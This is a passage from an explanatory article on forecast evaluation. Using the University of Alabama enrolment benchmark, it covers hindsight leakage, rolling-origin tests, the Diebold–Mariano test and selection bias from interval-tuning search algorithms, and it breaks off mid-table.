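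Outside forecasting, researchers usually test methods by k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the observations, divide them into k groups, and test on each group in turn after training on all the others. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes this as standard for classification and regression but warns that choosing a procedure is much harder with time series, whose observations depend on one another. Shuffling puts later years into the training data, so Chen's rule for 1976 could again draw on the jumps of 1979 and 1987.

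Information from the test years can also leak into a forecast when the researcher prepares the data. Many methods first rescale a series so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. If the maximum lies in the test years, the rescaled training data contain information about how high the series will go. The conclusions of *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* list normalisation, smoothing and decomposition as steps where researchers must guard against such leaks, even with a rolling origin.

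Some researchers deliberately train methods on data from after the test period. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* tests each flu season with methods trained on all the other seasons, treating later ones as if they were past, because new seasons arrive slowly and results from a single season are noisy. This is easier to defend for flu, where one season is fairly separate from the next, than for enrolment, where many of the students in one year's count are also in the next year's.

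Many forecasting papers, both within and outside the fuzzy literature, do not test their methods on later data. The systematic review *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* appraised 19 studies that forecast the disease in whole populations. Only three reported an explicit out-of-sample test over time.

### Replaying the original 22 years

A rolling-origin test is possible even without the later figures. The test keeps Chen's seven intervals and, at the end of each year, uses only the rules that the data so far support. If a label has no rule yet, the forecast is the midpoint of its interval, as in Chen's method.

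From 1972 to 1992 the squared errors of these forecasts total 14,069,837, which gives an MSE of 669,992. Chen's published forecasts have an MSE of 407,507 for the same years, so hindsight lowered the MSE by 39 per cent. The naive forecast, which uses no hindsight, has an MSE of 387,844.

The largest forecast error is in 1988. By the end of 1987, enrolment in the A4 range had been followed only by A4 or A3, so the method forecasts 16,000 students, but the actual number was 18,150. Chen's published forecast of 16,833 is closer because the rule behind it already includes the 1988 jump to A6.

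The method had hardly any rules in the first few years, but leaving out the first ten forecasts makes the comparison worse for it. From 1982 to 1992, its MSE is 864,196, against 469,078 for the naive forecast. The replay still slightly favours the method, because the intervals run up to 20,000 even for the years before 1988, when enrolment first passed 17,000.

### The years from 1993 to 2004

The simplest test on the later years freezes the rules as they stood in 1992 and needs only three of them. The forecast is 19,000 after a year with 18,000 to 19,000 students, and also after a year with 19,000 to 20,000. No year up to 1992 had 17,000 to 18,000 students, so the forecast after a year in that range is its midpoint, 17,500.

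The table shows how far each forecast missed, in students. The refitted rules use an expanding window with the same interval width.

| Year | Students | Forecast, frozen rules | Miss, frozen rules | Miss, refitted rules | Miss, naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 18,909 | 19,000 | 91 | 91 | 105 |
| 1994 | 18,707 | 19,000 | 293 | 293 | 202 |
| 1995 | 18,561 | 19,000 | 439 | 439 | 146 |
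| 1996 | 17,572 | 19,000 | 1,428 | 1,428 | 989 |
| 1997 | 17,877 | 17,500 | 377 | 377 | 305 |
| 1998 | 17,929 | 17,500 | 429 | 429 | 52 |
| 1999 | 18,267 | 17,500 | 767 | 767 | 338 |
| 2000 | 18,859 | 19,000 | 141 | 359 | 592 |
| 2001 | 18,735 | 19,000 | 265 | 235 | 124 |
| 2002 | 19,181 | 19,000 | 181 | 681 | 446 |
| 2003 | 19,828 | 19,000 | 828 | 828 | 647 |
| 2004 | 20,512 | 19,000 | 1,512 | 1,512 | 684 |
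| **MSE** | | | **527,924** | **571,674** | **226,038** |

On the twelve unseen years, the frozen rules have more than twice the MSE of the naive forecast, and the naive forecast is closer in nine of them. On the original 22 years, the two were practically tied.

Two years, 1996 and 2004, account for 68 per cent of the frozen rules' squared error, but the naive forecast is still more accurate without them. The MSE is then 200,976 for the frozen rules and 126,648 for the naive forecast. If the test stops in 2003, before enrolment left Chen's range, the figures are 368,086 and 204,055. Twelve errors are still very few, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether a gap of this size could be luck.

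Refitting makes the method slightly worse here, although Tashman generally advises it. Enrolment fell from A6 to A5 in 1996, which adds a third possible successor to A6 and lowers the forecast after an A6 year from 19,000 to 18,500. The lower forecast applies in 2000, 2001 and 2002, when enrolment was mostly rising again. Chen's method counts each kind of transition once, so a transition seen in a single bad year has as much influence as one seen in many years. A sliding window of 22 years would give the same forecasts as the expanding one, because all the rules in use date from 1988 or later.

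Most of the methods with lower published errors can't be tested this way, because they need the enrolment they are supposed to forecast, or at least its direction. Chen's high-order method of 2002 can, in principle. With its three-label rules fixed in 1992, it can forecast only two of the next twelve years, because for the other ten, no year up to 1992 came after the same three labels. Its forecast for 2003 is 19,500, which is 328 students too low and better than the naive forecast. Its forecast for 2004 is 18,500, which misses by 2,012.

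The simple baselines need the same check, because they too can look better than they are on the data used to choose them. Adding half of the latest change to the latest count did much better than the naive forecast on the original data, with an MSE of 249,511 against 394,333 for 1973 to 1992. From 1993 to 2004 its MSE was 227,052, no better than the naive forecast. Adding the old average rise of 277 students a year gave 223,966, which is no real improvement either.

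### Enrolment above 20,000

In 2004 Alabama's enrolment passed the upper limit of Chen's range, and from then on the frozen rules had no label for the current year's enrolment. Even with a label, their forecasts would have been too low, because no rule produces a forecast above 19,000.

To repair the method, a user could treat every enrolment above 20,000 as A7, the highest label, and go on forecasting 19,000. The user could instead add intervals of 1,000 students at the top and refit the rules each year.

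| Year | Students | Miss, highest label kept | Miss, new intervals added | Miss, naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20,969 | 1,969 | 469 | 457 |
| 2006 | 21,835 | 2,835 | 1,335 | 866 |
| 2007 | 23,878 | 4,878 | 2,378 | 2,043 |
| 2008 | 25,580 | 6,580 | 2,080 | 1,702 |
| 2009 | 27,052 | 8,052 | 1,552 | 1,472 |
| **MSE** | | **28,768,035** | **2,878,435** | **2,039,248** |

The first repair fails badly. The second does better because it turns the method into a rounded naive forecast. When enrolment enters an interval for the first time, there are no rules for that interval, so the forecast is its midpoint, which is this year's enrolment rounded. In this period, each year's enrolment was in the upper half of its interval, so rounding always lowered a forecast that was already too low.

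Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the same weakness in machine-learning models that work directly with the level of a series. The forecasts become much worse when the test values rise above any in the training data. A common remedy is to forecast the change from one year to the next and add it to the latest value. Stevenson and Porter worked with yearly percentage changes, so that part of their method is sensible, but it would need a rule for predicting the change.

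The naive forecast also did poorly in these five years, because growth was fast and persistent. The half-change rule was useful again, with an MSE of 772,091. In out-of-sample tests on this same university, a researcher who used only 1993 to 2004 would find no reason to prefer the rule to the naive forecast, while one who used only 2005 to 2009 would think it far superior.

### Counts that change after publication

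The longer table differs slightly from the benchmark where the two overlap. Jasim and colleagues give 19,366 students for 1991 and 18,804 for 1992, while the benchmark has 19,337 and 18,876. They kept the benchmark figures when they compared their method with earlier methods, so their paper contains both versions.

Universities often correct such counts. The University of Alabama's *Enrollment Reports* include a census report that gives an "early look" at official enrolment soon after the term's census date. The university's *Factbook 2024-25* (2025) attributes differences from earlier editions to corrections or updates. Either could explain the changes to the 1991 and 1992 figures.

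Revisions matter because a forecaster can use only the figures available at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for strictly reconstructing the data as they stood at each date, including revisions. The influenza study excluded every season before 2010/2011 from its evaluation because records of regional revisions began only in late 2009.

The two known revisions to the Alabama data barely affect the overall result. With the old 1992 figure, the naive forecast has an MSE of 225,210 instead of 226,038. But the revisions change which method is more accurate for 1993. The naive forecast is off by 105 students with the new figure and by 33 with the old one, while Chen's rules are off by 91 in both cases.

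A revision about the size of the 29-student change to 1991 could have changed Chen's rules much more. Enrolment in 1989 was 18,970, just below the boundary at 19,000. If the count had been 31 students higher, 1989 would be labelled A7, and the only successor of A6 in the data would be A7. The forecast after every A6 year would then be 19,500, and the MSE for 1993 to 2004 would rise from 527,924 to 880,091. Sorting counts into intervals can make a method less sensitive to small errors in the data, but it makes the method more sensitive to them when a count is near a boundary.

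### Holding out part of the benchmark

A few papers on fuzzy forecasting keep some of the 22 years for testing. *A novel method of fuzzy time series forecasting* (Bisht and Kumar, 2020) used 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for testing. Each example pairs one year's enrolment with the next year's, so 22 years provide 21 examples. Sixteen were used for training, which left five test years, 1988 to 1992.

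Their method gives each year two numbers, the index of its interval and its position within that interval. A support vector machine, which fits a smooth function while tolerating small errors, then predicts the next year's enrolment from those two numbers. They also tried a small neural network in its place. The results below are root mean squared errors, measured in students. The last two rows use the same test years but are not from the paper.

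| Method | Error, 1988–1992 |
|---|---|
| Aladag | 2,758.9 |
| Bas and others | 2,758.9 |
| Panigrahi and Behera | 1,590.8 |
| Pattanayak and others | 1,342.3 |
| Bisht and Kumar, support vector machine | 1,211.1 |
| Bisht and Kumar, neural network | 1,132.0 |
| Chen's 1996 method, frozen in 1987 | 1,090 |
| Naive forecast | 732 |

Bisht and Kumar's two methods beat the four rivals, but all six do worse than the naive forecast and even Chen's 1996 method. The comparison with the naive forecast is fair because their methods also receive the previous year's actual enrolment before each forecast.

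All 30 test-year forecasts in Bisht and Kumar's table are too low. The highest enrolment in the training years was 16,919, and every test year was above 18,000, so the methods had to forecast values well above any they had been trained on. Two of the rival methods have identical forecasts in all 22 years, although one uses a multiplicative neuron model and the other a different kind of neural network. This suggests that something may have gone wrong when Bisht and Kumar reprogrammed them.

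The test years were not completely unseen either. Bisht and Kumar set the range and the intervals from all 22 enrolments. Two of their seven cluster centres, at about 18,190 and 19,125 students, can only reflect the test years, since no training year came near them. Bisht and Kumar also rescaled the data so that the 1991 figure, 19,337, became 1. The model was therefore built using information about how far enrolment would rise, and its forecasts were still too low.

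It is also unclear which of the two versions a user should have chosen in 1987. The neural network did better on the five test years, but nobody could have known that beforehand. When a paper presents two versions, readers who remember the better one are choosing a method partly by its results on the test years.

Hewamalage and colleagues tested similar models on a simulated random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. In such a series the naive forecast is the best possible in theory. Its root mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Those models worked with changes rather than levels and so followed the naive forecast closely. The much larger gap on the enrolments probably comes more from the new range of values than from a general weakness of support vector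 machines.

### When a short series is all there is

The University of Alabama's *Factbook* has a table of fall enrolment that goes back to 1831. Even the series from 1948 would have given a forecaster in 1992 a history of 45 values rather than 22. Researchers who use the enrolment series can reasonably object that university planners have short series, and that a test on hundreds of long series would not resemble their problem, but Alabama is an odd example because its records go back so far.

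Another objection is that holding back data is wasteful when there are so few observations. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that simulated out-of-sample tests are not automatically the best way to compare models, and that simpler and more compelling procedures use the full sample. But this does not justify the comparison tables, because their in-sample errors are not adjusted for how flexible each method is.

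*Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026), a study from Massey University in New Zealand, is an example of a careful test on short series. It forecasts the number of new students at a public university, with separate series for domestic and international students. Each series has 19 annual values, from 2007 to 2025. The study uses an expanding window and forecasts one year ahead from each origin. It rescales the data with figures from the training window only, which avoids the leak in Bisht and Kumar's test.

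They compared ten pretrained forecasting models with ARIMA and the naive forecast, which they call persistence. The pretrained models had been trained on large collections of other time series and were not trained further on the enrolments. They come from three families: Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM. The table gives the average error in students for some of them, with the rank among all twelve methods in brackets.

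| Method | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-Tiny | 358.1 (1) | 205.2 (6) |
| Naive forecast | 371.5 (2) | 209.6 (8) |
| Chronos-Bolt-Small | 372.6 (3) | 189.3 (3) |
| TimesFM-200 | 397.3 (7) | 236.4 (12) |
| Moirai-Small | 506.2 (9) | 168.8 (1) |
| Moirai-Base | 531.5 (12) | 183.6 (2) |

The models ranked differently for domestic and international students, although both series came from one university, covered the same years and went through the same test procedure. The best model for international students was ninth for domestic students, and the worst for domestic students was second for international students. ARIMA was tenth for domestic students and ninth for international students. A paper that had used only the domestic series would have recommended Chronos and dismissed Moirai.

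Domestic numbers moved fairly smoothly, while the border closure of 2020 caused international numbers to collapse. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues suggest that small Chronos models suit smooth series and Moirai suits disrupted ones. That may be right, but they had only one series of each kind, so the explanation fits these results and has not been tested on any others.

Against the naive forecast, the gains are modest for domestic students. Only one of the ten pretrained models beat it, by about 13 students a year, or less than 4 per cent. If root mean squared error is the measure, the gap almost vanishes, at 455.3 against 456.6. For international students seven of the ten did better, and the best reduced the average miss by 19 per cent. (Pretrained models may have seen test data during training, but this seems unlikely for a university's internal records.)

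Any test design yields few forecasts. A series of 19 annual values allows at most 18 one-year-ahead forecasts, and fewer when the first model is fitted to more than one value. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues advise caution because of "the limited number of forecast origins".

The study also tested whether outside information improved the forecasts. For domestic students, it used an index of how difficult conditions at the university were each year, which large language models scored from 0 to 100 based on short written summaries. With the index, Chronos-Bolt-Tiny's average miss fell from 358.1 to 321.3 students, while ARIMA's rose from 508.8 to 698.1. For international students, the study used Google search data, which made some models more accurate and others less. None of the results with search data beat Moirai-Small without it.

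These gains deserve less weight than the results without outside information. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues kept the index only in the settings where it had improved the forecasts, so the choice of where to use it depended partly on the test years. The index may also contain some hindsight, even though the language models were told not to use later evidence. The summary for 2019, which would inform the forecast for 2020, includes the phrase "pre-COVID pressures intensified", which nobody could have written at the end of 2019.

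## What twenty-one forecast errors can establish

The naive forecast's MSE is 19,663 lower than that of Chen's 1996 method on the benchmark years, and 301,886 lower on the twelve years after 1992. Either gap could reflect a real difference in accuracy, or it could come from the particular years tested. The standard way to judge this is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995).

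### How the test works

The test needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a forecast error is. Squared error is the usual choice, but Diebold and Mariano also allowed others, including losses that penalise a forecast more for being too high than too low. For each year, the researcher subtracts one method's loss from the other's to get the loss differential, d. For the enrolments:

d = (error of Chen's method)² − (error of the naive forecast)²

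A positive d means that the naive forecast was closer. In 1976, d was 474,721 − 22,201 = 452,520. If the two methods are equally accurate in the long run, d averages zero over many years. In a short record the average will differ from zero by chance, so the test divides it by its standard error, the typical size of such chance differences:

DM = (mean of d) / (ω / √T)

T is the number of forecasts, and ω² is the long-run variance of d:

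ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γ₁ is the covariance between one year's d and the next year's. The covariance terms matter when a method's good years come in runs, because neighbouring years then partly repeat the same information. For forecasts h years ahead, Diebold and Mariano kept the terms up to γₕ₋₁, since the errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated when they are h or more years apart. One-year-ahead forecasts need only γ₀.

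With many forecasts, a DM value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With few, this cutoff is too lenient. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiplied the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compared the result with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. For one-year-ahead forecasts the corrected test is simply an ordinary t-test on the mean of d. For 21 forecasts made six years ahead, the factor would be 0.74.

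### Chen's method against the naive forecast

| Year | Squared error, Chen | Squared error, naive | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 190,969 | 258,064 | −67,095 |
| 1973 | 17,689 | 92,416 | −74,727 |
| 1974 | 484,416 | 687,241 | −202,825 |
| 1975 | 1,600 | 583,696 | −582,096 |
| 1976 | 474,721 | 22,201 | 452,520 |
| 1977 | 157,609 | 85,264 | 72,345 |
| 1978 | 19,321 | 66,564 | −47,243 |
| 1979 | 651,249 | 894,916 | −243,667 |
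| 1980 | 7,396 | 12,544 | −5,148 |
| 1981 | 198,025 | 281,961 | −83,936 |
| 1982 | 1,960,000 | 912,025 | 1,047,975 |
| 1983 | 253,009 | 4,096 | 248,913 |
| 1984 | 731,025 | 123,904 | 607,121 |
| 1985 | 700,569 | 324 | 700,245 |
| 1986 | 256 | 674,041 | −673,785 |
| 1987 | 737,881 | 765,625 | −27,744 |
| 1988 | 1,734,489 | 1,666,681 | 67,808 |
| 1989 | 900 | 672,400 | −671,500 |
| 1990 | 107,584 | 128,164 | −20,580 |
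| 1991 | 113,569 | 81 | 113,488 |
| 1992 | 15,376 | 212,521 | −197,145 |

The last column adds up to 412,924, so the mean is 19,663. The standard deviation is 426,744, more than twenty times the mean. Dividing it by √21 gives a standard error of 93,123, so t is 19,663 / 93,123, or about 0.21. With 21 forecasts, t has to reach 2.09 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur about five times in six.

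The choice of loss makes little difference. Chen's method has a slightly smaller average absolute error, 499 students against 510, with a t-statistic of −0.12.

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, describe two tests that don't assume the differentials follow a normal distribution. Both give exact results even for short records, provided that the years are independent. The sign test counts the years in which each method was closer. Chen's was closer in 13 of the 21 years, and a significant result would have needed 16. The signed-rank test ranks the differentials by size, ignoring their sign, and compares the rank totals of the two methods. It also assumes that the differentials are symmetric around zero when the methods are equal. The ranks total 121 for the years when Chen's method was closer and 110 for the rest, and an even split would be 115.5 each.

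For 1993 to 2004, the frozen rules have more than twice the MSE of the naive forecast, but the t-statistic for the difference is only 1.8, below the significance threshold of 2.20 for twelve forecasts. Half of the gap comes from 2004 alone.

### The smallest gap the test could find

With the variability seen in the benchmark years, the gap in MSE would have to reach 2.09 × 93,123, or about 194,000, to be significant, which is half the naive forecast's MSE. A test would still miss a true gap of that size about half the time, because the gap in any one sample is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80 per cent power, the true gap would have to be about 274,000, or 71 per cent of the naive forecast's MSE.

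The same reasoning gives the number of years needed to detect a smaller gap, δ, with 80 per cent power:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 426,744 / δ]²

A 10 per cent reduction in the naive forecast's MSE is a gap of 38,784, which would take about 950 independent years to detect. A 25 per cent reduction would take about 150. These figures assume that d stays as variable as it was between 1972 and 1992. Its variability would be different for another rival method.

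Sample-size calculations of this kind seem to work fairly well when data are plentiful. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) simulated comparisons between exact prediction intervals and intervals that were too narrow or too wide. At the sample size calculated for 80 per cent power, the Diebold–Mariano test had 74 to 84 per cent power. A stricter method, whose guarantee against false positives holds in finite samples, needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many forecasts to match it.

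Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how many times larger one method's error variance has to be than the other's for significance at the 5 per cent level. For forecasts without bias, this is the ratio of their MSEs. The answer depends on how closely the two methods' errors move together, as these simulated thresholds show:

| Correlation between the methods' errors | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
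|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

The errors of Chen's method and the naive forecast have a correlation of 0.79, so the ratio needed is between 1.41 and 1.96, whereas the actual ratio is 1.05. Ashley concluded that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate. Even 96 quarterly forecasts of US share prices were barely enough in one of the paper's examples, where a statistical model's MSE was 16 per cent lower than that of a no-change forecast and the difference was significant at the 6 per cent level on the Diebold–Mariano test.

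### Why 21 years may count for fewer

The calculations so far treat the years as 21 equally informative draws from one stable process. The table of differentials gives several reasons to doubt this.

The years 1982 and 1988 dominate Chen's squared error, but only 1982 matters much for the comparison. In 1988 both methods missed the jump by about 1,300 students, so their losses nearly cancel. The loss differential for 1982 is more than twice the sum of all 21 differentials. Without that year, the mean differential changes sign, to −31,753, and t becomes −0.39. Which method has the lower MSE therefore depends on one year, although the test finds no significant difference with or without it.

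Ashley gives an example in which a single observation made one model look clearly better than another. Two models forecast US wheat consumption for 16 quarters, one using Chicago wheat prices and the other Kansas City prices. The Kansas City model's MSE was 19 per cent lower, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, put the significance level between 0.3 and 3 per cent. But both models made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction in MSE was 15 per cent and the median significance level rose to 8 per cent. Ashley advises plotting the errors before testing them.

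Relative accuracy can also change during the test. From 1982 to 1985, enrolment stayed between 15,100 and 15,500 while Chen's rules forecast 16,000 or more, and the naive forecast had an MSE about 651,000 lower. In the other 17 years, Chen's method had the lower MSE, by about 129,000. The overall mean depends on how many years of each kind fell between 1972 and 1992, so a university with fewer flat years might well give the opposite result. A separate test on the flat years would prove little, because they can be identified only in hindsight.

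*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power when the methods differ only during part of the sample. It may have none if each method is better for part of the sample and the differences cancel. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test is better at finding temporary differences because it compares the methods over a shorter window that moves through the sample. But very short windows make its false-positive rate unreliable in small samples, so it offers little help with 21 years of data.

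Autocorrelation is hard to rule out with only 21 years of data. The correlation between each year's d and the next is only 0.04, and allowing for it would raise the standard error from 93,123 to about 96,700. But a correlation estimated from 21 values has a standard error of about 0.22, so the true value could easily be 0.4. At 0.4, if the dependence faded geometrically, the 21 years would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the test's power falls as such dependence increases. Beyond a certain threshold the test has no power, and it also wrongly rejects equal accuracy when it is true.

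### Methods that are nearly the same

Similar methods are easier to compare because most of their errors cancel. Song and Chissom's 1993 forecasts are identical to Chen's in 16 of the 20 years that both cover. With the forecasts as Chen printed them, Song and Chissom's MSE is lower by about 14,600, with a standard error of 16,900. To be significant, the gap would have had to be about 35,000, or 8 per cent of Chen's MSE for those years, whereas in the comparison with the naive forecast it would have had to be half the MSE.

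This precision is partly an illusion, since the 16 zeros give no evidence about which method is better when the two disagree. The methods disagree in only four years, and each is closer in two of them. Even if one method had been closer in all four, the sign test could not have reached the 5 per cent level, because a clean sweep by either method would happen by chance one time in eight. In a literature where each new method modifies an earlier one, a small standard error may mean little more than that two methods rarely differ.

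### Why in-sample errors break the test

The test treats any list of errors as errors of real forecasts, so it cannot detect when a method has used the enrolments it was meant to forecast. Yin and colleagues' model, which reproduces every enrolment exactly, would beat the naive forecast with a t of about 4.1 over 1972 to 1992. Chen's high-order method of 2002, whose only errors come from rounding, would beat it with a t of about 3.2 over its 19 years. Both results are significant at the 1 per cent level, but neither is evidence of forecasting skill.

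Fitting causes a milder version of the problem even without an outright leak. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, work through the case of linear regression. Take n observations with noise of variance σ², and fit k coefficients by least squares. Each coefficient adapts partly to the noise, which lowers the sum of squared errors on the data used for fitting. On new data with the same predictor values, the same adaptation raises it:

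average in-sample sum = (n − k)σ²

average out-of-sample sum = (n + k)σ²

When least squares fits six coefficients to 21 observations, the squared errors sum to 15σ² on average, where σ² is the noise variance. On 21 new observations under the same conditions, they would sum to 27σ² on average, which is 1.8 times as large. Chen's six rules are not least-squares coefficients, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a six-part system can gain by fitting 21 values. The gap between the published errors and those from the year-by-year replay, which used only the rules known at the time, is similar.

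Hansen and Timmermann also simulated how easily useless predictors can seem to help. They chose a margin by which a regression with four such predictors would beat the true model in sample 5 per cent of the time. To have the same chance of winning by that margin out of sample, a researcher would need to try 4,845 of these regressions and keep the best.

The t of 0.21 comes from an unfair comparison, because only Chen's method was fitted to the test years. It is informative that Chen's method still did no better, but the significance level is not valid for future forecasts.

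Out of sample, the fitted method is at a disadvantage instead. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, considered a series whose changes are unpredictable, so that a linear model would be as accurate as a no-change forecast if its coefficients were known. They showed that the model's out-of-sample MSE is still expected to be higher, because it estimates coefficients that are really zero. A researcher testing whether changes in enrolment are predictable at all should correct for this.

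A university planner instead wants to know whether the forecasts a method would have produced, including estimation errors, are any better. A method that is sound in principle can still be a poor choice when it has to be estimated from 21 observations. Giacomini and White (2006) designed a framework for the planner's question in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*.

### Reliability with very few forecasts

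The corrected test rarely gives false alarms for genuine one-step-ahead forecasts, even in tiny samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, ran 10,000 simulations for each of several sample sizes, testing at the 10 per cent level, with the two methods' errors independent. The last two columns show the difference in MSE in the power simulations and how often the test detected it after an adjustment for the slightly different false-alarm rates.

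| Forecasts | False alarms | Ratio of the two MSEs | Differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5% | 12 | 71% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 7 | 82% |
| 32 | 10.2% | 3 | 68% |
| 64 | 10.3% | 2 | 70% |

A test based on few forecasts usually errs by missing real differences. In simulations with 16 forecasts, the test missed the difference almost one time in five, even though one method's true MSE was seven times the other's.

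For forecasts several steps ahead, the estimate of the long-run variance can be negative, which makes the standard error impossible to calculate. For six-step-ahead forecasts with no autocorrelation, this happened in 22 per cent of the simulations with 16 forecasts and in 42 per cent of those with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which automatically makes the difference count as significant. In these simulations that rule raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 47 per cent. Harvey and colleagues recommend a different variance estimator for such cases, but prefer the 1997 correction for one-step-ahead forecasts, the kind that most enrolment papers report.

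### No detected difference is not equality

A t of 0.21 does not show that the two methods are equally accurate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in MSE runs from about −175,000 to +214,000. Taken at face value, that interval is compatible with Chen's method having an MSE anywhere from 45 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher than the naive forecast's, and differences that large would matter to a planner.

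To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to choose a margin too small to matter and then show that the gap lies inside it. With a margin of 10 per cent of the naive forecast's MSE and a true gap of zero, this would take about 1,040 independent years for 80 per cent power. Establishing that the methods are practically equal is slightly harder than detecting a 10 per cent difference between them.

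### What a longer series can add

A longer run of Alabama enrolments would help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many years. Using the 61 year-to-year steps between 1948 and 2009 would reduce the smallest significant gap from 50 to about 28 per cent of the naive forecast's MSE if the variability stayed the same. The variability would probably change, because the university grew several-fold over that period and squared errors tend to grow with enrolment.

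Large differences can be detected with fewer forecast errors. The year-by-year replay for 1972 to 1992 and the refitted rules for 1993 to 2004 together form a rolling-origin test of Chen's method over 33 years. Its MSE is about 634,000, against 329,000 for the naive forecast. Neither part is significant by itself, but together they give a t of 2.6, above the threshold of 2.04. The naive forecast was closer in 25 of the 33 years, which is also significant by the sign test. Nobody planned this combined test before seeing the results of its parts, so its exact significance level should be treated with some caution. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that the naive forecast was the better of the two for this university, although the difference was detectable only because Chen's method had nearly double the MSE.

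Even 950 years of Alabama data could show only that one method is better than another at forecasting Alabama's enrolments. They would not show how the ranking of methods varies between universities, let alone between enrolments and share prices.

Data from many series raise the number of errors much faster, but may not add as much independent information. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared forecasting methods on monthly sales at an online marketplace for technical services. By the Diebold–Mariano test, no method was significantly better than the company's own on the market total, with 126 errors, but 19 were on individual customers, with 66,068 errors. The customer errors fell in the same calendar months, so one shock to demand could affect thousands of them at once. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differentials within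 each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages, and all 19 results remained significant.

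## How reuse and tuning produce winners by chance

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that a researcher chose two methods before seeing their errors. But researchers usually choose the method they publish because its error was low on the same enrolments that appear in the comparison table. The lowest of many errors is low partly through luck, so it overstates the method's accuracy. Statisticians call this selection bias.

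A single author can produce a winner by chance by trying many settings and keeping the best. A whole field can do the same even if each author tries only one method, because they all use the same 22 numbers and one method has to come first. Journals make this worse if they prefer methods that beat the previous record, since readers then never see the failed attempts.

### Search algorithms that set the intervals

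The position of the interval boundaries strongly affects in-sample error, so authors began to choose the boundaries with search algorithms. Chen and Chung used a genetic algorithm in 2006. It keeps a collection of candidate lists of boundaries, combines pairs of them, makes random changes and discards the lists with the highest errors. Kuo and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation in 2009, in which every candidate moves towards the best lists found so far. Shahraki and Ebrahimi (2015) used harmony search, which assembles each new list from pieces of earlier good ones, and allowed the intervals to overlap. In their review of the field, Bisht and Kumar also mention ant colony optimisation and an "imperialist competitive algorithm".

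All these algorithms minimise a number, which in the enrolment papers is usually the MSE over the benchmark years. The authors then report the minimum as the accuracy of their forecasts.

Radmehr and Gharneh (2012) describe such a search in *Forecasting Method Based on High Order Fuzzy Time Series and Simulated Annealing*. They take the lowest and highest enrolments as the ends of the range, so 14 intervals need 13 boundaries between them. The program starts with 13 random boundaries, sorts the years into the resulting intervals, derives the rules, forecasts the same years and computes the MSE. Then it changes some boundaries and computes the MSE again. In about four steps out of ten, it redraws some boundaries anywhere in the range. In the rest, it shifts two boundaries, keeping each between its neighbours.

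If the MSE falls, the program keeps the new boundaries. If the MSE rises, the program may still keep them, with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the relative rise in MSE and T is a "temperature" that falls from 4 to 0.001 during the search. A change that raises the MSE by 10 per cent has a 98 per cent chance of acceptance at the start and practically none at the end. Accepting some bad changes early on stops the program from settling for the first fairly good list it finds.

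One run tries 200 changes at each of 300 temperatures, for a total of 60,000 lists of boundaries. Radmehr and Gharneh also tuned the search's eight settings on the Alabama enrolments, running 36 combinations three times each. Going by their table of combinations, these trial runs alone scored about 2.2 million lists.

The table below gives the MSEs they report for methods that use only the current year's label.

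| Intervals | Free boundaries | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 132,963 | 119,962 | 121,052 |
| 9 | 8 | 96,244 | 90,527 | 85,777 |
| 10 | 9 | 85,486 | 60,722 | 53,115 |
| 11 | 10 | 55,742 | 49,257 | 40,814 |
| 12 | 11 | 54,248 | 34,709 | 28,962 |
| 13 | 12 | 42,497 | 24,687 | 20,745 |
| 14 | 13 | 35,324 | 22,965 | 16,643 |

Simulated annealing has the lowest error in every row but the first. This is a reasonable way to compare search algorithms, because they are designed to find low values. But the error also falls with every added boundary, whichever algorithm is used, and the last row has 13 free boundaries for 21 forecasts.

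A method of this kind has to give the same forecast after every year in the same interval, so a reader can work out from the printed forecasts where the boundaries lie. Three of the years had almost the same enrolment:

| Year | Students | Forecast for the next year | Actual figure |
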